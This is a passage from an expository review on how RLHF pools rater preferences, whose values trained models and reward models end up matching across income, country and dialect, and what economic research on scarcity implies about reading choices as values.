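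Inconsistency can also help people with more at stake. Someone who gains little from either answer chooses almost at random, so such raters' choices partly cancel out, while people who gain a lot choose more consistently. The table uses the same 80% and 20% groups and the same utilities as before, but varies β for everyone:

| β | Share of choices for tips | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
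| Very large | 80% | Tips |
| 1 | 58% | Tips |
| 0.5 | Just under 50% | Grant information, barely |
| 0.2 | 46% | Grant information |

Noisy choices therefore carry some information about how much people gain, which perfectly consistent choices do not. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this fact to calculate how much average utility a training method can lose. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume one comparison per rater. With β = 5, a rater choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the best 99.3% of the time. In the worst case, even the best training method then delivers only about 40% of the average utility that developers could achieve if they knew everyone's utilities.

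The worst-case loss ratio for standard RLHF increases with β. For large β, it is at least twice that of the best method, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers keep the trained model close to its starting point. Typical losses may be much smaller.

Developers can't count on noise to protect a minority, because hardship may also affect how consistently people choose. If low-income raters were in a hurry and had a β of 0.1 while everyone else had a β of 1, raters would choose tips 64% of the time, compared with 58% if both groups had a β of 1. Having less time would reduce the influence of the students with the most to gain.

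### When misreporting pays

People who care about the result may do better by choosing dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known this about the Borda count. In the three-answer example, 60% of raters like A best, but B gets the highest score because it beats C easily. If some of A's supporters, making up just over 10% of all raters, pretended to prefer C to B, B would win less than 80% of its comparisons with C. Its average would then drop below 60%, and A would come first.

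Raters can also sway the reward model by exaggerating their preferences. In the row of the table where β is 0.2, high-income raters choose tips only 55% of the time, because they have little at stake. If they chose tips every time, the overall share of choices for tips would rise from 46% to 82%, and the reward model would favour tips again. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can remove the advantage of exaggerating by counting only which answer each person favours on each question. In the Pell Grant example, such a vote would ignore the low-income students' greater need, but it would also stop other people from overstating theirs.

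Removing every reason to misreport can lead to much worse results for the group. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that two methods designed for raters with diverse preferences can both reward misreporting. With one of them, a single dishonest rater could wipe out almost all the benefit to the group in the worst case. They also proved that, without further assumptions, any method that never rewards misreporting can do k times worse than the best possible result, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a voting rule that never rewards dishonesty must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

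Raters may not act on the incentives that these results describe. To use the trick against B, a rater would need some idea of which answers were competing and how other people would choose. A contract worker who will never use the assistant has little reason to try, but an organised group of users with a shared cause has more reason and could coordinate its choices.

### When pooling does little harm

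A reward model doesn't need to capture how much rich and poor raters each gain from an answer if they agree on which answer is better. Suppose one answer gives the correct deadline for an aid application and another gives the wrong one. High-income students might gain 1 unit of utility from the correct date and low-income students 10, but everyone would choose the correct answer, which would also have the higher expected utility. Halpern and colleagues observe that pooled training has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. The harm comes from questions where people's circumstances change which answer they prefer.

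Even then, the majority's choice may do the most good on average. In the Pell Grant example, it does whenever low-income students gain less than 4 from the grant information. When the minority has only slightly more at stake than the majority, following the majority reduces the average benefit little or not at all.

Majority preference also has a democratic defence. Elections give everyone one vote, whatever they stand to gain or lose, partly because there is no agreed way to check whether one person's gain is ten times another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". The Borda count can also be defended where it departs from the majority. Halpern and colleagues explain that it tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable, although critics say this rewards blandness. In the three-answer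 example, B gives every rater at least some benefit, while A gives 40% of them nothing. Someone who cares about leaving nobody out could reasonably prefer B despite its lower expected utility.

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding up utilities instead. As Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise it, if society's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine how to compare one person's utility with another's. If each rater's favourite answer counts as 1 and their least favourite as 0, the tips have an expected utility of 0.8 and the grant information has 0.2, so expected utility favours the tips, as the majority does.

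The disagreement is therefore partly about how to measure what is at stake. Giving every rater an equal vote treats one student's chance of affording college as equal to another student's slightly better essay, which is hard to defend. Equal stakes may be a reasonable assumption in other cases, such as a dispute about tone or politeness, and a developer who wanted to assume otherwise would need evidence about raters' lives that their choices don't provide.

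The democratic defence also depends on who gets to vote. High-income students outnumber low-income ones in the example because more of them bought the product, and the mix of incomes among all college applicants may be quite different. Someone who believes in majority rule could therefore still support weighting the data to match the people the assistant is meant to serve. The company also asked users only what they wanted to see. Some of them might have answered differently if they had known, as voters in an election do, that they were helping to decide for other people.

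Unlike an election, which produces one result for everyone, an AI assistant can give different people different answers. If the college assistant knew each student's income and answered accordingly, the average benefit would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, compared with 2.0 from giving everyone grant information and 0.8 from giving everyone tips. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested this idea in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and trained on the results with Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF that seeks the policy hardest to beat in direct comparisons. When everyone got the same policy, the best single policy for the worst-served group would have given that group 28% more benefit than it received. A related method that took account of people's groups reduced this shortfall to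 8%. An assistant could use income this way only if students were willing to disclose it or the system could infer it reliably.

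## Whose values do trained models end up matching?

If training on pooled choices favours the majority of raters, trained models may agree with some groups more than with others. Researchers test this by asking a model the questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. Large surveys also record income and financial hardship, which preference datasets usually leave out.

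### Ten models and 50,116 survey respondents

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered in 2023 and 2024. The questions cover subjects such as climate change, gay rights and trust in other people. In 21 of them, respondents read a short description of a person, for example someone who wants to be rich, and rate how much they resemble that person.

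The researchers asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions. They asked each question 20 times in English and used each model's most common answer. Their main analysis leaves out eight questions that at least one model refused every time.

For one person, one model and one question, the score is:

agreement = 1 − (distance between the two answers / number of answer options)

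If a person picks 2 and the model picks 4 on a five-option scale, the distance is 2 and the agreement is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A person's score is their average agreement over all the questions, and a group's score is the average of its members' scores.

Average agreement ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, but these averages are a poor measure of shared values. A model that always picks the middle of five options is never more than two steps from anyone's answer, so its score can't fall below 0.6, and some of the high-scoring models did lean towards the middle. The researchers therefore measured how far each group's agreement with a model was from that model's average, then averaged these differences across the ten models.

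Agreement with the models rose with income, education and occupational class. People who had known financial difficulties in childhood agreed less than people who had not, and unemployed people were below average. The gap between people who felt best and worst about their household's income was 0.0385. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents, while women scored only 0.0095 higher than men. Agreement was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, a difference of 0.0896. People living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than people in cities, so the models did not simply match urban professionals.

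These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question with five options, moving one step closer to the model adds 0.2. The income gap is therefore equivalent to the better-off group being one step closer on about one question in five and equally close on the rest. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is equivalent to one step on slightly less than half the questions. A lean this slight would not make the model's answers seem foreign to the other group, but it could still matter if millions of people use the model for advice.

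The income gap also comes from data pooled across all the countries, with nothing else held constant. Some of it may exist because people who struggle on their income more often live in countries where agreement is low for other reasons.

### Why reweighting hardly changed the country gaps

Countries' scores could differ only because their populations have different characteristics. For example, Sweden might score higher than Bulgaria because more Swedes have degrees. Wightman and colleagues tested this by weighting respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 characteristics, including age, education, income and religion. They gave more weight to people whose backgrounds were rare in their own country but common in the whole sample.

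The weighting barely reduced the spread of the country averages, so the social mix does not explain most of the differences between countries. The standard deviation of the averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4. A Swede and a Bulgarian with similar incomes and schooling still tend to differ in how much they agree with the models. The weighting left some imbalances, especially in religion, but these are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

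Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, about as much as the 15 characteristics combined. Together, country and the characteristics explained 28% to 43%. For six of the models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about personal values. The researchers suggest that the broader questions may reflect a country's politics and media more than what its people care about in their own lives.

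### What reward models favour

Preference data enters only some stages of a commercial model's training, so reward models offer a more direct test of its influence.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of US opinion. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages using the rule from the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups. On a question with two options, if the model's split is 70% to 30% and a group's is 60% to 40%, the match is 0.9 out of 1.

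The result was almost the reverse of the European one. People with family incomes below $30,000 were among the best-matched groups, as were Southerners and people with less formal education. The order of the income groups was similar across the seven reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means identical orders. The order of the education groups was less consistent, at 0.42.

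Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. One used European respondents and finished commercial models from 2025 and 2026, while the other used Americans and older, mostly small reward models. The measures also differ. A reward model that scores all the options similarly produces nearly equal percentages for them, so it most closely matches groups whose members disagree. If low-income Americans were more divided than others on these questions, they would look well matched even to a reward model that had learned nothing about their views. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that AI training favours the rich.

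Elle also tried describing a group to the reward models, or telling them to answer as one of its members. This made little difference, and most matched the groups better without these prompts. An assistant that knows a user's income may therefore still need training on how income changes what people want.

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared nine reward models with people's real choices instead of their survey answers. They took pairs of AI answers that PRISM's participants had rated and checked whether each model gave the higher score to the answer the participant preferred. For each characteristic, they then calculated the gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. The table gives the smallest and largest gaps across the nine models, and the number of models with statistically significant differences between groups at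 the 5% level.

| Characteristic | Smallest gap (percentage points) | Largest gap (percentage points) | Models with significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 7.3 | 7 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4 of 9 |
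| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Employment status | 1.3 | 5.3 | 8 of 9 |

The measure exaggerates the gaps for religion because it compares the two most extreme groups, and a characteristic with many small groups will produce a wide gap by chance. One reward model had a 10-point gap for religion that was not statistically significant. Education, which was among the clearest patterns in Europe, made a reliable difference for only two of the nine models. PRISM did not record income, so the audit can't test the income gap.

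Some of the disagreement may come from the answers being compared. PRISM's participants wrote their own requests, so different groups judged different pairs of answers. If one group's pairs were closer in quality, every reward model would agree with that group less often, even if its members had the same values as everyone else. Participants' favourites often changed within minutes, which suggests that many of the choices were close. A fair comparison would give every group the same pairs and account for how ambiguous each pair was before attributing the remaining disagreement to demographics.

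In a second test, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then had a reward model score the answers. Among the religious categories, non-religious perspectives got the highest average score. American perspectives scored higher than Latin American or Middle Eastern ones. The result for religion fits the European survey, in which less religious people agreed with the models more. But GPT-4o wrote every answer, so a low score may reflect a poor imitation of a group rather than its members' views.

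### When the same request comes in another dialect

The way people write also depends on their background. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the US and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used software to translate 1,843 requests, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into the dialect. Speakers of the dialect had checked the software's translation rules. A reward model was correct if it scored the better answer higher.

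All 17 reward models were less accurate on the texts translated into African American Language. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. In one example, the reward model preferred the answer that refused to give a partner's iPhone PIN when the request was in the original English. When the request was translated as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the answer that supplied a PIN. The reward models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the request was in African American Language.

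The results were less consistent for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated themselves. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two had no significant preference. Most of these texts were social media posts with no request attached, whereas reward models normally score replies to requests. But speakers had rated some of the software's changes as only moderately natural, so the reward models may have penalised awkward writing as well as the dialect. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that reward models handle unfamiliar wording poorly, but there is weaker evidence that they penalise the dialect itself.

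A reward model's scores can also depend on who is asking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only a demographic detail in each request and kept the answer identical. The reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the detail was "white" or "male". This bonus may not affect training much, because every answer to the same request would get it. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the version of the request it was scoring, so training would reward a language model for answering differently when only the demographic detail changed. Different answers are helpful when the detail changes what a person needs, as income does for a student applying for aid, but race and gender often don't change what a person needs.

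### Did the preference data cause the match?

If a model matches the values of well-paid graduates better than those of people who struggle to pay their bills, the reason may be that most of its raters were graduates, or that graduates wrote more of the text it learned from before any rater saw its answers. Wightman and colleagues found that people who spent the most time online were among the best matched, and suggest that these people may have written more of the training text. This does not explain why people who spent the least time online were also well matched.

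Written guidelines could have the same effect. A company that instructs its model to support equal rights will bring the model's answers closer to those of people who already support them. The European survey contains several questions on gender equality and gay rights, and Wightman and colleagues think these may account for part of the gap between religious and non-religious respondents. Most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. Refusals ranged from under 1% of Mistral Large's answers to 21% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Many of the questions the researchers had to leave out were controversial, so the gaps might have been different if every model had answered them.

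The best way to separate these causes is to change one stage of training and keep the others the same. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, did this by changing the language model on which a reward model is built. They first studied ten existing reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had these models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". Gemma and Llama already differed in this way before they were trained as reward models.

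The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using identical preference data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With more data it shrank further, and it had mostly disappeared after roughly 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that point. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other developers had trained by a different method on more than 630,000 comparisons.

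Two reward models can therefore learn from the same raters and still favour different values. The raters matter too, since the gap narrowed with more data, and models that Ali and colleagues trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the study did not cover income. Still, it shows that a model's values alone are not enough to identify who its raters were.

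Comparing a model before and after preference training is another way to isolate the effect. Ryan and colleagues (2024) did this and, according to Li and colleagues, found that the training changed performance by different amounts for users in different places. Murthy and colleagues (2026) tracked how models traded off competing values during RLHF. According to Christian and colleagues, Murthy's team found that differences between starting models were largest at the beginning and narrowed without disappearing. Neither study compared rich and poor people, so neither can show whether preference training produced the income gap in Europe. Testing that would require giving a commercial model the same survey at each stage of its training, but companies rarely release the earlier versions.

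### Does a closer match mean better help?

Agreement with a group's survey answers is a poor measure of how well a model serves that group. Someone behind on the rent may need to know how to challenge an eviction notice, and a model's answers about European unification don't show whether it can help with that. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not even predict how a model behaves in conversation.

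Matching a group's answers more closely can also make a model worse. One of the survey's questions asks whether climate change comes from natural processes, human activity or both. A model that answers accurately will score lower with any group in which many people blame natural processes, but adopting their mistake would not help them.

The match matters more when advice depends on values. The survey measures how important people think it is to make their own decisions, follow family customs and care for the people nearby. A model that favours independence might recommend a job in another city to a user who would rather stay close to their parents. If models lean towards the values of better-off people on questions like these, other users may get advice that doesn't suit their lives. The European study gives reason to worry about this, but it did not test any advice.

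The dialect study comes closer to measuring the quality of help. A question about blood test results needs the same careful answer in any dialect, so a reward model that scores a worse answer higher when the question is in one dialect is a failure for the person who asked. An assistant need not imitate its users' dialect to help them equally well. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

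Closing the gaps between groups is not enough either, because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would treat all groups equally and be useless to them. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained reward models to give similar scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. For a small model built on Llama, the average gap across the nine characteristics fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points, but the model's score on a test of ordinary chat answers also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8. Agreement improved for the groups that had been poorly matched but fell slightly for some well-matched groups.

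## Do choices made under hardship show what people value?

People who are short of money may choose differently from others because they want different things, or because they want the same things and can't afford to wait for them. If a lack of money explains a choice, the choice should change once they have enough.

### Fifty dollars today or sixty in a month

Suppose a person has no savings and owes $50 in rent today. Someone offers them $50 now or $60 in a month, and they take the $50.

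Economists describe patience with a discount factor, δ, which is how much a dollar next month is worth to a person today. Someone with a δ of 1 cares about both months equally. A learning system that knew only the two offers and the choice would calculate:

50 ≥ δ × 60, so δ ≤ 0.83

This would make the person extremely impatient. At a monthly δ of 0.83, $100 due in a year is worth only about $11 today.

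Now suppose the only other way to get $50 today is to borrow it and repay $65 in a month. If the person waits for the $60, they have to borrow $50 to pay the landlord. Next month they receive $60, repay $65 and end up $5 short. If they take the $50, they pay the landlord and owe nothing. Taking the $50 is therefore the right choice even for someone who doesn't discount the future.

More offers of the same kind wouldn't correct the system's mistake. The person would turn down any later payment below $65, so the system's estimate of δ would settle at 50/65, or about 0.77. This number reflects the price of the loan and contains no information about the person's patience.

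Economists face this problem when they use such offers to measure how patient poor households are. In a 2014 version of their paper, Dean and Sautmann model people who consider their wider finances when they answer, so their answers depend on how badly they need money now compared with later. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, tested the idea in Mali and found that people's answers varied with their savings and recent financial shocks. They conclude that these experiments may not identify preferences but are useful for studying financial constraints.

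A reward model trained on the choices of raters whose rent was due could make the same mistake, and a user with savings who followed its advice would lose $10.

### Choices before and after payday

If a lack of cash makes people take money sooner instead of waiting for more, their choices about money should change when their pay arrives, while their choices about things that can't pay a bill should stay the same. Carvalho, Meier and Wang tested this in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016) with 3,821 people in the US whose household income was $40,000 or less. About half had no wealth apart from their homes, or had more debts than assets.

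The researchers asked when each person's next payments would arrive, then randomly assigned people to take a second survey either about a week before payday or just after it. Those surveyed before payday typically had about a third less in the bank than those surveyed after, and had spent 20% to 33% less over the previous week.

In the money task, participants divided $500 between an earlier and a later payment, with up to 3% interest for waiting. The earlier payment would go out either that day or in four weeks. About one in a hundred participants were paid according to one of their choices. Making the earlier payment immediate increased the amount people took early by $10.60 more before payday than after it. Economists call the extra pull of immediate rewards present bias.

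In the effort task, participants chose between a shorter survey due within 5 days and a 30-minute survey due within 35 days. They then made the same choice with both deadlines pushed back 85 days. Both groups were more inclined to put off work when the shorter survey was due soon, which is another form of present bias. But the before-payday group was no more inclined to do so than the after-payday group. The estimates don't rule out an increase of about 2 percentage points in the monthly discount rate before payday, compared with 9 points for present bias in general.

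The groups also took similar risks with money, made equally consistent choices, and did about equally well on tests of memory, attention and reasoning. If being short of money had made people more impatient in general, their choices about effort should have changed too. Carvalho and colleagues think limited access to credit is a better explanation. In support of this, the effect on money choices was clear among people without a credit card and about half as large among people with one. However, this difference was not statistically significant, and people may treat effort and money differently for reasons unrelated to credit.

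The experiment also tested only a brief shortage that everyone knew would end. Both groups were poor, so comparing them can't show whether years of poverty change what people value.

### Sudden losses and unpredictable bills

Losing income can also affect people's choices when they have no bills to pay. Haushofer and Fehr (2019), in *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*, gave 148 men in Zurich either 1,000 or 100 points, worth about 14 francs or 1.4 francs. The men then earned more by counting zeros in tables for half an hour. Half of the men given 1,000 points unexpectedly lost about 919 points, and half of those given 100 gained the same amount. The men who lost points ended up with the same average income as the men who had been poor throughout.

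All the men then chose between smaller payments that came sooner and 30 francs that came later. The researchers fitted their choices to a formula with two kinds of discounting:

value today of x francs in t months = β × δ^t × x

Here δ measures ordinary impatience, and β measures an extra penalty on anything that isn't immediate, with a lower β meaning a larger penalty. The average β was 0.75 for men who had lost money and 0.89 for men who had always been poor, so any delay took an extra 25% off a payment's value in the first group and 11% in the second. Ordinary impatience did not differ significantly, and being poor throughout had no effect compared with being rich throughout.

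The evidence for this effect is weak, because each group had about 37 men and the difference in β was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The result also seems to contradict the payday study, since losing about 13 francs in a laboratory shouldn't leave anyone unable to pay the rent. Haushofer and Fehr found no sign that stress or a wish to win the money back explained the result. One explanation they leave open is that a sudden loss makes the future seem riskier, so people prefer a payment they can collect sooner. In that case the loss changed the men's beliefs about the future and may not have changed how much they cared about it.

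Mitra, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *Present-Focused Behavior as a Rational Adaptation to Precarity*, used a farming game to study how risk affects people's choices. Players filled a 40-slot field with apples, rice or teak. Apples and rice paid quickly, while teak took six rounds to grow but was profitable and safe. In some rounds, a shock pushed farming costs above the player's budget. In the first experiment, 69 players planted an average of 0.34 fewer teak plants after these shocks. In the second, 19 players who faced no shocks planted more teak as the game went on, although their budgets were just as small.

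The third experiment compared two groups that faced 16 shocks each. Players who couldn't predict the shocks cut their teak by 1.6 plants on average, while players who had advance warning and faced regular shocks made no significant change. The comparison covers only the rounds just before and after each shock, so it may miss some planning. For example, a player with advance warning could have planted less teak from the beginning and kept planting the same amount.

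The researchers also used a simulation to find how far ahead it is best to plan. When shocks were rare, even someone with few resources did best with the longest plan available, which was 1,000 steps. When shocks hit in 30% of steps, the best plan was about 270 steps for someone with few resources and 570 for someone with more. Short plans can therefore be sensible when life is unpredictable. The warehouse worker who turns down a nine-month course may expect, correctly, that a car repair or a cut in hours would force them to drop out. An assistant that treated this as impatience might recommend self-discipline when an emergency grant would help more.

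### Money worries and mental performance

Another theory is that money worries use up attention and make people decide less carefully. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday* that small changes in cash flow can have large psychological effects on people with low and irregular incomes. If they are right, some raters' choices may reveal little about their values or needs.

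The best-known evidence comes from a 2013 study of sugarcane farmers in India by some of the same researchers. Carvalho and colleagues reanalysed the data and report that the farmers took 19% longer to respond on a test of mental control before the harvest than after it. But when Carvalho's team gave a version of the same test to people in the US, those surveyed before payday were no slower than those surveyed after it. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect a tenth of the size. The harvest may have mattered more to the farmers than payday did to the Americans, although the limited spending data don't suggest that the farmers' finances changed much more.

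Later results depend on the place as well as the test. In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) asked 479 adults in two rural regions of China to imagine unexpected expenses. A random half imagined large bills, such as 20,000 yuan due within a week, and the others imagined much smaller ones. In Yunnan, people who imagined the large bills scored 55% on a reasoning test, compared with 62% for the others. In Shaanxi, where participants' average income was less than half as high, the large bills made no significant difference. People in Shaanxi may already have been so worried about money that an imaginary bill added little.

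The imaginary bills did not make people in either region significantly more present-biased. This result does not support the usual prediction about scarcity, but it fits the rent example, because an imaginary bill leaves a person's bank balance unchanged. In Yunnan, the bills did affect which vaccine people chose. About 82% of those who imagined the large bills chose the vaccine with the lowest risk of side effects, compared with 65% of the others. The bills did not change their choices between gambles for money.

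*From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* (Huang and Zhu, 2026) reports a survey of 468 people in Yunnan. Those who felt shorter of money also reported being worse at planning, and people who reported worse planning tended to be less concerned about the future but more willing to take risks. The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether money worries weakened people's planning or poor planning led to money worries. The paper also cites a review of earlier research, which found that financial scarcity consistently predicted a preference for sooner rewards. The review found mixed results for risk and little support for overloaded attention as the cause.

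*Economic Status and Decision-Making Behavior* (2026) reports that people with lower incomes took longer to decide and were more susceptible to decoys. A decoy is an option that few people would choose but that makes a similar, better option look more attractive. If raters who compare AI answers show the same pattern, a bad third answer could affect poorer raters' choices more than richer raters'. The study did not change anyone's income, however, so education or other differences might explain the result.

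### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

Circumstances might also affect moral judgements, where the person choosing has nothing to gain. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used an online game to collect nearly 40 million such judgements from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. In the game, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the player decides who dies. The characters differ in age, sex, fitness and social status, and some cross the road illegally.

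Players everywhere tended to save larger groups over smaller ones and younger people over older ones, but other preferences varied with national conditions. In countries with a wider gap between rich and poor, players more strongly preferred to save high-status characters, such as executives, over low-status ones, such as homeless people. In poorer countries with weaker legal institutions, players were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

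Awad and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Living with inequality may teach people to value the poor less, or the values may come first, since a belief in equality could both keep a country's incomes closer together and make its people treat the characters more equally. They don't claim to have found the cause. Their results held up when they controlled for several other differences between countries, but controls can remove only the differences that researchers have measured.

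The sample is another problem, because people chose to play. Players in an unequal country may have been richer and better connected than most people there, as early AI users in poor countries probably are. Among the 492,921 players who completed a survey about themselves, income and other personal characteristics had only small effects on the choices. This makes it less likely that players' own incomes explain the results, but inequality might still affect everyone in a country. Following people who move between countries, or whose country becomes more unequal, would be a better test.

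Differences in the preference about illegal crossing may not reflect different values. Awad and colleagues suggest that players in countries with weak institutions are used to seeing people break rules without punishment. Where almost everyone crosses on red, doing so is weak evidence of how careful or considerate a person is. Two players could agree that reckless people deserve less protection and still disagree about whether the pedestrian in the picture is reckless.

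The format of the game also affected the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that players had to choose which group to save and could not say that the car should treat both equally. They asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK how cars should be programmed, and gave about half of them that third option. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 88% saved the women, but 98% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Most also chose equal treatment for age, fitness and status.

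In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They argued that wording the third option as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy but attract fewer people. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and 85% of people still wanted cars to ignore status. But the new wording lowered support for equal treatment by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

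The team also released answers from 585,531 players who had used sliders to show how much each characteristic should count. The middle of each slider meant equal treatment. Most players still wanted to save younger people, which conflicts with Bigman and Gray's result for age. The slider answers clearly differed from choices in the game only for social status. Players had tended to save high-status characters in the game, but on the slider they most often chose equal treatment.

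Both sides' evidence suggests that the game gave a misleading picture of what people think about status. This weakens the most striking result about inequality, because many players rejected the preference that varied with inequality when asked about it directly. Some may have moved the slider to look fair. Even so, a system trained only on the players' choices between characters would have learned a bias that they didn't endorse. Like the players, raters often can't reject both options they are given.

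### Why behaviour alone can't identify values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system can't work out from behaviour alone which choices reflect values and which reflect pressure or error, however many choices it observes.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two parts. The reward function contains what the person wants, and the planner turns those wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. The learning system observes only the actions. To make its task as easy as possible, they assume it already has full information about how the world works and what the person would do in every situation. In the rent example, that information would include the rent, the loan and every choice the person would ever make.

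Even then, any reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour. The proof is short. Pick any set of wants, then pair it with a planner that ignores wants and simply produces the actions that the system observed. At least three odd explanations fit everything a person does:

- They want nothing, and their actions follow a fixed script.
- They want to do exactly what they do at every moment, and never make a mistake.
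- They want the opposite, and get every decision wrong.

The usual way to reject such explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest account that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each explanation. By this measure, the three odd explanations are among the simplest, because describing them takes little more than a record of the person's behaviour. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse. This version is about as simple as the original because it adds only two minus signs.

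A realistic explanation probably takes a longer program, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic program is longer but don't prove it, and they note that all the results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language.

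People still work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. An AI system needs some too, such as the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that people's errors are random. Developers need assumptions even when they ask people directly, because an answer is also behaviour. They have to assume that people are sincere and know what they want, which is often reasonable but can't be proved from behaviour.

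### What extra data would separate the explanations?

The theorem rules out learning without assumptions, but more data can help a lot if we make a few ordinary ones, such as that people understand the offers and aren't trying to do badly. Under these assumptions, the table shows four explanations for taking $50 today over $60 in a month, and what each would predict if one thing changed.

| Explanation | Choice after payday, with the rent paid | Choice before payday, if a bank guarantees the $60 |
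|---|---|---|
| Rent is due and loans are expensive | $60 | $50 |
| The person doubts that the $60 will arrive | $50 | $60 |
| The person cares much less about next month | $50 | $50 |
| The person wants to save but can't resist cash | $50 | $50 |

The first test identifies a constraint and the second a belief. Neither separates the last two explanations, but a third test could. People would choose today between $50 in twelve months and $60 in thirteen. Someone who can't resist immediate cash would probably pick the $60, since neither payment is close. Someone who always cares much less about the following month would still pick the $50.

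But the person who can't resist cash has now made two conflicting choices, and another offer of money can't show which one reflects their values. Many people would trust the choice made in advance because temptation had less influence on it. That is a normative assumption, and the person might disagree with it.

Some researchers have built explanations like these into the learning method. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 by Owain Evans and colleagues, who estimated people's preferences together with specific planning errors, such as looking only a short way ahead. Evans and colleagues also showed that treating errors as random can go wrong when a person keeps making the same mistake. But researchers have to decide in advance which errors are possible. A method that allows for short-sightedness but not for expensive loans would probably classify the tenant as short-sighted.

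Dean and Sautmann (2014) discuss how repeated offers to the same households, combined with data on savings, income and financial shocks, could separate patience from limits on borrowing. Developers could similarly show raters the same pairs of answers at random points before and after payday. If a rater's choices changed with their bank balance, that would suggest a financial constraint. But the payday effect was only about 2% of the $500 people were dividing, so a study like this might need thousands of raters.

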